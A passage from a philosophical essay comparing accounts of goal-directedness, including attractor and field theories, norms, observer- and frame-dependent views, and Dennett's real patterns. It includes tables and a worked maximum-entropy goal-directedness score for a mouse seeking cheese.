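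For Babcock and McShea, almost anything can be a field. Their examples include the mosquitoes of Arctic Alaska, which drive caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes, and the sloping bank of a lake, which directs rain back into the water. So they would agree with the reader who compared Walker's thesis to water flowing into a stream. On their account the rain is goal-directed, though only minimally, like McShea's rolling ball.

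The theory explains well how an animal can keep finding its way, but it is less convincing about what makes one outcome the goal. Moths fly towards a lamp and cockroaches run away from it, although the same light surrounds both. Both insects can locate the lamp from the field, and the difference in how they respond comes from inside them.

### Freedom and failure under determinism

An entity with a goal may fail to reach it. A lion that always caught the gazelle would not need to try, and most acorns never become oaks. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, conclude that goals require some freedom and argue that determinism allows it. They define freedom as movement independent of a particular field. The helium atoms in a balloon go wherever the balloon goes, but they can move about inside it. In that respect they are free of the balloon, even if physical laws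 determine every collision.

A homing torpedo that follows the sound of a ship in a perfectly straight line has no freedom from the sound field. Two kinds of external influence can make it depart from that line. It may snag on kelp, which Babcock and McShea call lateral freedom, or an ocean current may carry it off course as a second, overlapping field. Autonomous freedom, in their terms, comes from inside the system. A bacterium in a food gradient swims in straight runs and tumbles at random between them. The gradient lengthens the runs that happen to lead towards food, but the cell's own machinery produces the tumbling and the direction of each run.

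This is an unusual use of "freedom", as they acknowledge, since a passenger bumped on a bus is laterally free. Lateral freedom explains how an entity can fail in a deterministic world, because one field is never the only influence on it. But a flicked marble also has lateral freedom. Only autonomous freedom, which depends on the entity's internal organisation, helps to distinguish the bacterium from the marble.

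García-Valdecasas bases an objection to field theory on that organisation. *Living systems are targeted* (García-Valdecasas, 2025) argues that the theory counts too many physical processes as purposeful because it ignores the difference between *terminal* and *targeted* processes. Terminal processes run down. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* gives as examples sugar dissolving in tea, magnets pulling together and frozen food thawing. Targeted processes use the same tendencies to keep a system away from equilibrium. A living thing uses terminal processes to prevent its own decay and produces its own sources of guidance.

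Babcock and McShea have a partial reply. They require only that a field be outside the thing it guides, and that thing may be a small part of an organism. Thyroid hormones, for example, circulate through the whole body and act on the heart and liver. But this doesn't answer the main point of the criticism. The body makes those hormones and would die without them, whereas the marble does nothing to make or repair the bowl.

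### Four systems compared

The table applies the conditions to a marble in a bowl, a thermostat with its heater, the yeast cell cycle and a heat-seeking missile.

| Condition | Marble | Thermostat | Yeast cell cycle | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 74% of the model's states | Yes, within range |
| Recovery from a brief disturbance | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
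| Compensation for a lasting change | No | Yes, up to the heater's power | Sometimes | Yes, if the target turns |
| Response could have differed | Only with another bowl | Yes, with other wiring | Yes, with other links | Yes, with another program |
| Attractor far from equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes, in a living cell | Only in flight |
| Flint's optimizing system | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New target after a small internal change | No | Yes, by turning the dial | Yes, through a checkpoint signal | Yes |
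| Guidance by an enclosing field | Minimal | Yes, by the air's temperature | Yes, by chemical conditions in the cell | Yes, by the target's heat |
| Makes its own sources of guidance | No | No | Yes, as part of the cell | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. The missile fits Heylighen's condition badly because hitting its target destroys it, and wreckage is no longer far from equilibrium. Several of the answers for yeast are true of the living cell but not of the ten-node model, which leaves out energy. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* argues that something which can maintain itself and reproduce only as part of a larger unit is a poor candidate for having goals. On that view, the candidate is the whole yeast cell, and its cell cycle is one of the ways it stays alive.

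Only the last condition separates the yeast from both machines. Whether that condition should matter depends partly on what we want to use the word "goal" for. For example, an engineer predicting a missile's path gains nothing from learning that the missile can't repair itself.

### Representations and norms

Some philosophers think no amount of convergence is enough. An inventor might spend years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. No starting state leads to success under the actual laws of physics, so the basin of attraction for her goal is empty, yet we know what she is trying to do. The simplest explanation is that she has an idea of the finished machine. Tugby discusses the proposal that every goal-directed system contains such an internal representation, which fixes the goal even if the system never reaches it. He objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally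 have representations.

*Mind Everywhere* is much more permissive and defends the use of mental concepts for cells and tissues. Its main evidence is that experimenters can redirect how tissues develop by altering the electrical signals between cells. Babcock and McShea draw the opposite conclusion from such work and think that an electrical field guides the cells. In one experiment, researchers briefly altered the electrical state of a flatworm fragment, and it grew a head at each end. Its descendants did so again whenever researchers cut them, although their genes were unchanged. The results show that something other than the genes stores the target shape, but they don't settle whether storing a shape amounts to having it in mind, since a thermostat's dial also stores a target.

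A different proposal is that a goal requires a norm, a standard by which behaviour can be correct or mistaken. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, apply this to processes that involve no thought, such as blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that normally touches the blood only when a vessel is damaged. If the same sequence is exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery, a clot forms there too and may block the artery. Both clots form equally reliably, so a measure of convergence would count both as successes. Hill and colleagues call the second a mistake because the point of clotting is to prevent dangerous bleeding.

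They also explain why where a process stops can be a poor guide to its goal. Eating serves to nourish the body's tissues, but nutrients take hours to reach them, and an animal that ate until the nutrients arrived would eat far too much. Animals stop earlier, partly because their stomachs stretch, so an observer who judged only by where eating stops would take a stretched stomach to be its goal.

It is hard to say where the norm comes from. Tracing a missile's norm to its designers explains one purpose by another. Hill and colleagues start from what organisms need to survive and reproduce. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise base norms on how an organism maintains itself, and reject the more common view that norms come from what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. They still describe goals as temporary attractors, so on their account a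 goal requires convergence as well as a norm. Self-maintenance can't account for every norm, since a honeybee usually dies from stinging a mammal, and the sting benefits the colony instead.

Even so, convergence alone doesn't distinguish success from failure, as norms do. If a marble sticks on a crumb halfway down a bowl, it doesn't reach the bottom, but nothing has gone wrong. In the yeast model, a short cut to the resting state ends at the same attractor as a normal division, yet it would be a failure for a real cell.

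## Where the agent is located

The yeast model's shortcut counts as a failure only if we consider the whole cell. The gas in Maxwell's thought experiment appears to contract on purpose only if we leave out the demon. If the presence of a goal depends on what we include, the agent might be in the system, in the boundary around it or in the observer who draws that boundary.

Samengo attributes apparent goal-directedness mostly to the observer. She compares observers to tailors who cut agents out of the world. She writes that a plant grows because we call the stuff that grows every spring the plant, and not the dirt it leaves on the ground every autumn. Similarly, a species improves because we count the survivors as the species and leave out the corpses of those that failed.

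### Searching for a boundary

In Samengo's account, an observer searches the subsets of a system's variables for one whose entropy falls, and then ignores the other variables. In the position-and-memory system with a blank memory, the observer picks out the position. Even ten variables, as in the yeast network, give 1,023 subsets to try.

But the search can also fail. Suppose all sixteen states of position and memory are equally likely. The swap only rearranges them, so they remain equally likely. Any variable we compute from the state, such as the sum of the two numbers or whether they match, therefore has the same probabilities before and after the swap, so no choice of boundary or coarse-graining will produce a fall in entropy.

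Samengo says she would be very surprised by a universe in which nobody could define an agent, because entropy would have to grow at the same pace everywhere, and disorder is unlikely to arise so uniformly. She overlooks a universe in equilibrium, where all microstates are equally likely and no variable converges, for the same reason as in the toy system. Observers can find agents in our universe because its entropy can still grow.

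She does think the world itself plays some part. The end states of a goal-directed process resemble one another, so they can serve as the ordered input for another process. For example, simple cells can combine into more complex cells, which can then form multicellular organisms. An observer who has learned to recognise one kind of agent can then use the same method at the next level.

According to Samengo, observers look for agents because doing so makes prediction easier. Nobody can keep track of everything in a dog's brain, but anyone who assumes that the dog wants to bury its bone can predict roughly what it will do. Brains evolved to make such predictions, so she regards observing goals as itself a goal-directed activity. Attributing too many goals makes predictions worse, as when people see a hidden intention behind every event.

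That explains well why we divide the world as we do, but it is a poor reason for locating the agent in the observer. The assumption about the bone saves effort only because of how the dog behaves. If the dog dropped its bones at random, assigning it a goal would not make its behavior easier for any observer to predict.

### Evolution in place of the observer

A reader signing as Conrad made a similar point on the contest forum. Samengo had written that cell division seems productive only because we don't define the waste as part of the cell. Conrad replied that dividing cells create the conditions for more division, while their waste may feed other cells but doesn't pass on the information that keeps replication going. The distinction between a cell and its waste is therefore not arbitrary, and in a way the repeated cycle of reproduction sets the boundary that an observer would otherwise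 have to choose.

Samengo partly conceded this. If observers can learn to detect agents, she wrote, something in the world must make agents learnable. Someone who wanted to describe the future with the fewest variables and the simplest rules would also follow the cells, because cells go on to replicate and waste does not. That description would be simple whether or not it helped anyone survive.

Conrad didn't want to call the distinction objective. He thought that the difference between an organism's ancestors and everything else exists from the standpoint of its lineage, and disappears if the lineage dies out. The last claim is hard to accept, because even though the dodo is extinct, it is still true that its ancestors reproduced and their droppings did not.

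Another reader, Laurence Hitterdale, asked whether the world might create agents by itself. Samengo compared this to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. But she admitted that the right subsystem "exists in nature, even if nobody observes it". If so, observers find agents rather than produce them, which is a weaker claim than the one in her essay.

### The observer observed

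Samengo finds her account harder to apply to ourselves than to other things. We can accept that a dog's purpose is part of our model of the dog, but we experience our own purposes directly. She suggests that a self with purposes is also a compressed representation, made by an observer located in the same brain. She leaves open whether this observer is the self, contains it, lies within it or only overlaps with it.

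She conjectures that brains create selves by the same method they use for dogs and cars, but with far more information, including conscious thoughts and the detailed state of the body. She mentions Douglas Hofstadter's idea that a mind's circular observation of itself is essential to being a self. She isn't sure whether this explains anything or just connects two unexplained things, and she says she cannot complete the explanation.

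Ohmura and colleagues point out a more general problem. If an outside agent has to draw the line between a system and its surroundings, another agent has to draw the line around that one, and so on. This regress is serious if agents exist only once somebody has drawn a boundary. But if Samengo's reply to Hitterdale is correct, a brain can be a goal-directed subsystem before anything represents it as one, and the regress is harmless. How the brain comes to represent itself remains unexplained.

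### A thermostat in several frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, put a reference frame where Samengo puts the observer. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards to make decisions. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Following an earlier definition by Barandiaran and others, they require four properties:

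- *Individuality*: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- *Source of action*: the system acts, and is not just pushed around.
- *Normativity*: the system has a goal or norm.
- *Adaptivity*: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal.

A reference frame is the set of commitments we need to make before we can check these properties. Abel and colleagues argue that we need a reference frame for each property, and a thermostat is an example that illustrates why.

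If we treat a thermostat as an agent, its boundary could enclose only the device on the wall, or the heater as well. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity. Whether the heater's switching on originates in the thermostat or in the air in the room depends on which variables we include in a model of causes and effects.

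The goal is even less certain, because we can describe anything with outputs as pursuing some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A goal that assigns the same reward to every outcome fits any behaviour, since no action is worse than another. We need a further principle to exclude such goals, for example that a goal should be useful for prediction.

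Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes we count. A thermostat changes its output with the temperature but always follows the same rule, so it is adaptive only if we count changes in output as well as changes in the rule.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples support the first claim better than the second. The broken thermostat gives the same output whatever its input, so it fails the test of adaptivity on both readings. They say they have not yet defined frames mathematically and don't know which principles for choosing them are defensible. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes choosing the smallest boundary that makes the agent most efficient at goal-directed work, but we can't measure that work without already knowing the goal.

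Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They want a test based on what happens inside the system, and they distinguish three classes. In the first, outputs depend directly on inputs, without memory. Systems in the second have internal states but follow fixed rules. In the third, the system's past activity changes the rules themselves. Only the third class can contain agents, though not every system in it is one.

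Kagan and colleagues' classes also depend on how a system is described. Consider a device that multiplies its input by a number $w$ and adjusts $w$ after each result. If we treat $w$ as part of the rule, the rule changes and the device is in the third class. But if we treat $w$ as part of the device's internal state, one fixed rule covers both the multiplication and the adjustment of $w$, and the device is in the second class. They give on/off thermostats as an example of the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heater fully on or off, as an example of the second. Perhaps they have in mind that some thermostats remember whether the heater is on, but then we need to know which details of the thermostat to include in the description.

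### Patterns nobody has noticed

The idea that prediction justifies attributing goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that we can detect it only by adopting this stance and confirm it only by the stance's success. The stance works for people and chess computers, and to some extent for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

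An observer can choose a strategy for making predictions, but that choice doesn't determine whether the strategy works. Astrology, for example, is a strategy for predicting people, and it doesn't work no matter how many people adopt it.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates the idea with the string 0110111001101110. To keep the example simple, he counts one bit for each digit of the pattern and one for each digit of the string that doesn't match the repeated pattern, and leaves out the instruction to repeat. The first three rows of the table are his.

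| Description | Bits for the pattern | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out all 16 digits | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Repeat 10 eight times | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The last two descriptions are shorter than any of his, and this was true before anyone wrote them down. They are also equal in length, although one is exact and the other is simple but often wrong. Someone using the exact pattern would expect the next digit to be 0, and someone using the simple one would expect 1.

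More data could break this tie. If the same eight digits keep repeating, then at 32 digits the exact description still takes 8 bits, while the simple one takes 14. Dennett thinks that with people there may be ties that no further evidence breaks. Two observers may use different accounts of what a woman believes and wants, predict her equally well over many years, and still disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster tonight. He sees no deeper fact that would make one account the true one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops Dennett's idea mathematically, likewise treats the stance as optional and allows that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

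A system's behaviour can have a short description without the system having a goal. The pressure of a gas is a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, because one number replaces a long list of molecular collisions, but we can use it without mentioning an aim. The case for a goal is stronger when we have to mention one to describe the system economically. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life from some ten trillion cells. Anyone who recognises it can predict its next move by working out a good one, which is far easier than calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps.

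### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese, moves left or right, and either gets it or doesn't.

We first posit a goal, by assigning a value of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Next we need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. It might be clumsy, so we consider every success rate it could have, and for each rate take the most random behaviour that achieves it. That way we assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. In this case the probability of moving towards the cheese is

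$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, at $\beta = \ln 2$ it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always does.

Finally, we choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse and ask how much better it does than a coin toss. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse actually did. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

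$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats (one bit), and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score measures how much evidence each decision gives that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's value. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

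The score depends heavily on which variable we take as the target. The next table compares two targets, the cheese and the direction of movement (left or right).

| Behaviour | Target: cheese | Target: direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

If the target may be any combination of the cheese's position and the mouse's direction, every mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score. The broken thermostat raised the same problem, which MacDermott and colleagues avoid by excluding the system's own actions from the target. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score can also mean that nobody thought of the right target.

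In a larger test, a simulated agent had to reach a target region on a grid without falling off a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region, the score for the best behaviour fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed higher when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent headed for the nearest squares of the region, as if only those were its target.

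As with the swap and the addition, a record of what happened is not enough to calculate the score. The calculation also requires trying out different behaviours in the same environment.

### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such number measures an objective property. They adapt the mouse example to show where such a measure fails. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the number depends on whether our model treats the two directions as different outcomes.

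The score in the first case is zero, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence, though it fails to detect the goal of a hungry mouse in an empty grid. Scheffler's cat, which crouches at a hole with no mouse in it, raises the same problem. A better objection is that we can specify the goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want cheese, or cheddar, or that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. Swapping the cheddar for brie would rule out some of these, but we can always think of finer distinctions that we haven't tested.

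Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode their goals directly, since the same goal can be realised in many ways. But running each network on examples of both tasks would presumably have shown which one it had learned, so there was still a fact about its task that the program failed to detect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the opposite approach and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems that store information about their goals.

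Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects only the fit between a system and the model we use to describe it. They are right, but that fit depends on the system as well as the model. If we keep the model fixed and replace the mouse that scores 0.19 with one that scores 0.69, the score changes only because the mouse has changed.

### Systems that make their own boundaries

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that observer-based accounts miss the most important difference. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. If it were enough for an observer to identify a state that a system prefers, we could not distinguish norms that a system generates, such as what a cell needs to stay alive, from norms that somebody imposes on it, such as a thermostat's setting of 20 °C.

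Barandiaran and Rama explain where such norms come from. An organism produces its own parts, and some of them, such as a cell's membrane, actively separate it from its surroundings. The function of the heart is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need it to do so to keep working, and the heart also needs them. These relations determine how fast the heart should pump, so an observer can discover the right rate but doesn't set it.

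They extend the idea to behaviour. Each repetition of a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, much as flowing water deepens its own riverbed. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, they write, but in a web of habits that depend on one another, each can help or harm the rest. To be goal-directed in their sense, an action must begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end meaningfully, for instance when the animal registers success or gives up. A marble that stops at the bottom of a bowl fails the last condition because it doesn't register that it has arrived.

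A cell's membrane is more than a line drawn by an observer, because tearing it badly enough kills the cell, while redrawing the cell's outline in a diagram does nothing to it. Samengo's tailor can still choose to track half a cell, or a cell and the water around it, but these are not boundaries that the cell makes and depends on.

Self-maintenance excludes most of the boundaries we could draw around an organism, but it doesn't always leave exactly one. A spider makes its web and would starve without it, so we could draw the boundary around the spider alone or around the spider and its web. Barandiaran and Rama themselves include structures in the environment, such as tools, among the things that sustain an organised set of habits.

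López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise parts of the self-maintenance tradition for treating agency as a basic property of life without saying what evidence would count against it. They distinguish autonomy, in which a system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, from agency, which on their account requires the system to regulate its interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. A cell could therefore have its own boundary and norms without being an agent. Although they reject the idea that agency is something we attribute to a system, they say that the causal role of a biological structure can change with the scale and the phenomenon we are studying.

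### Velocity and temperature

Agency could be real even if it depends on how a system is described. Some well-established quantities in physics also depend on a frame or a level of detail.

Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct even if no one is watching, whereas Kagan and colleagues' objection would imply that her velocity is a property of a perspective. Velocity is objective once we specify what it is measured relative to. Similarly, the mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for direction, and both scores are facts about the mouse.

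But we can convert a velocity from one frame to another, here by adding 30, whereas nobody has a rule for converting a thermostat's agency under one boundary into its agency under another. Differences in velocity are also the same in both frames. If a second passenger walks forward at 3 metres per second, he moves 2 metres per second faster than the first, whether we measure from the train or from the ground. A few results about agency do hold in every frame, such as the absence of convergence when all sixteen states of the toy system are equally likely, but they are too few to make up a theory.

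Goals could still be real even though, like traffic jams, they are missing from the most detailed description of a system. Temperature is missing from that description too, yet hot tea cools in a cold room whether or not anyone describes it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson used temperature to defend the reality of beliefs. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and he thought two accounts of a person's thoughts could both be correct in the same way. Dennett rejects the comparison because both scales always lead to the same prediction about whether a puddle will freeze, whereas two accounts of a person can lead to different predictions about what she will do next. He is right that goals are less definite than temperatures. We may never settle whether the mouse wants cheese or cheddar, but either way it runs to the cheddar and ignores the stone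 beside it.

Thermostats respond to temperature, and animals can respond to goal-directedness in other animals. A gazelle, for example, may flee from a hunting lion but keep grazing near a resting one. Samengo would count the gazelle as an observer that has found an easy way to predict the lion. But the lion was already hunting before the gazelle looked up, so the hunting did not depend on the gazelle observing it.
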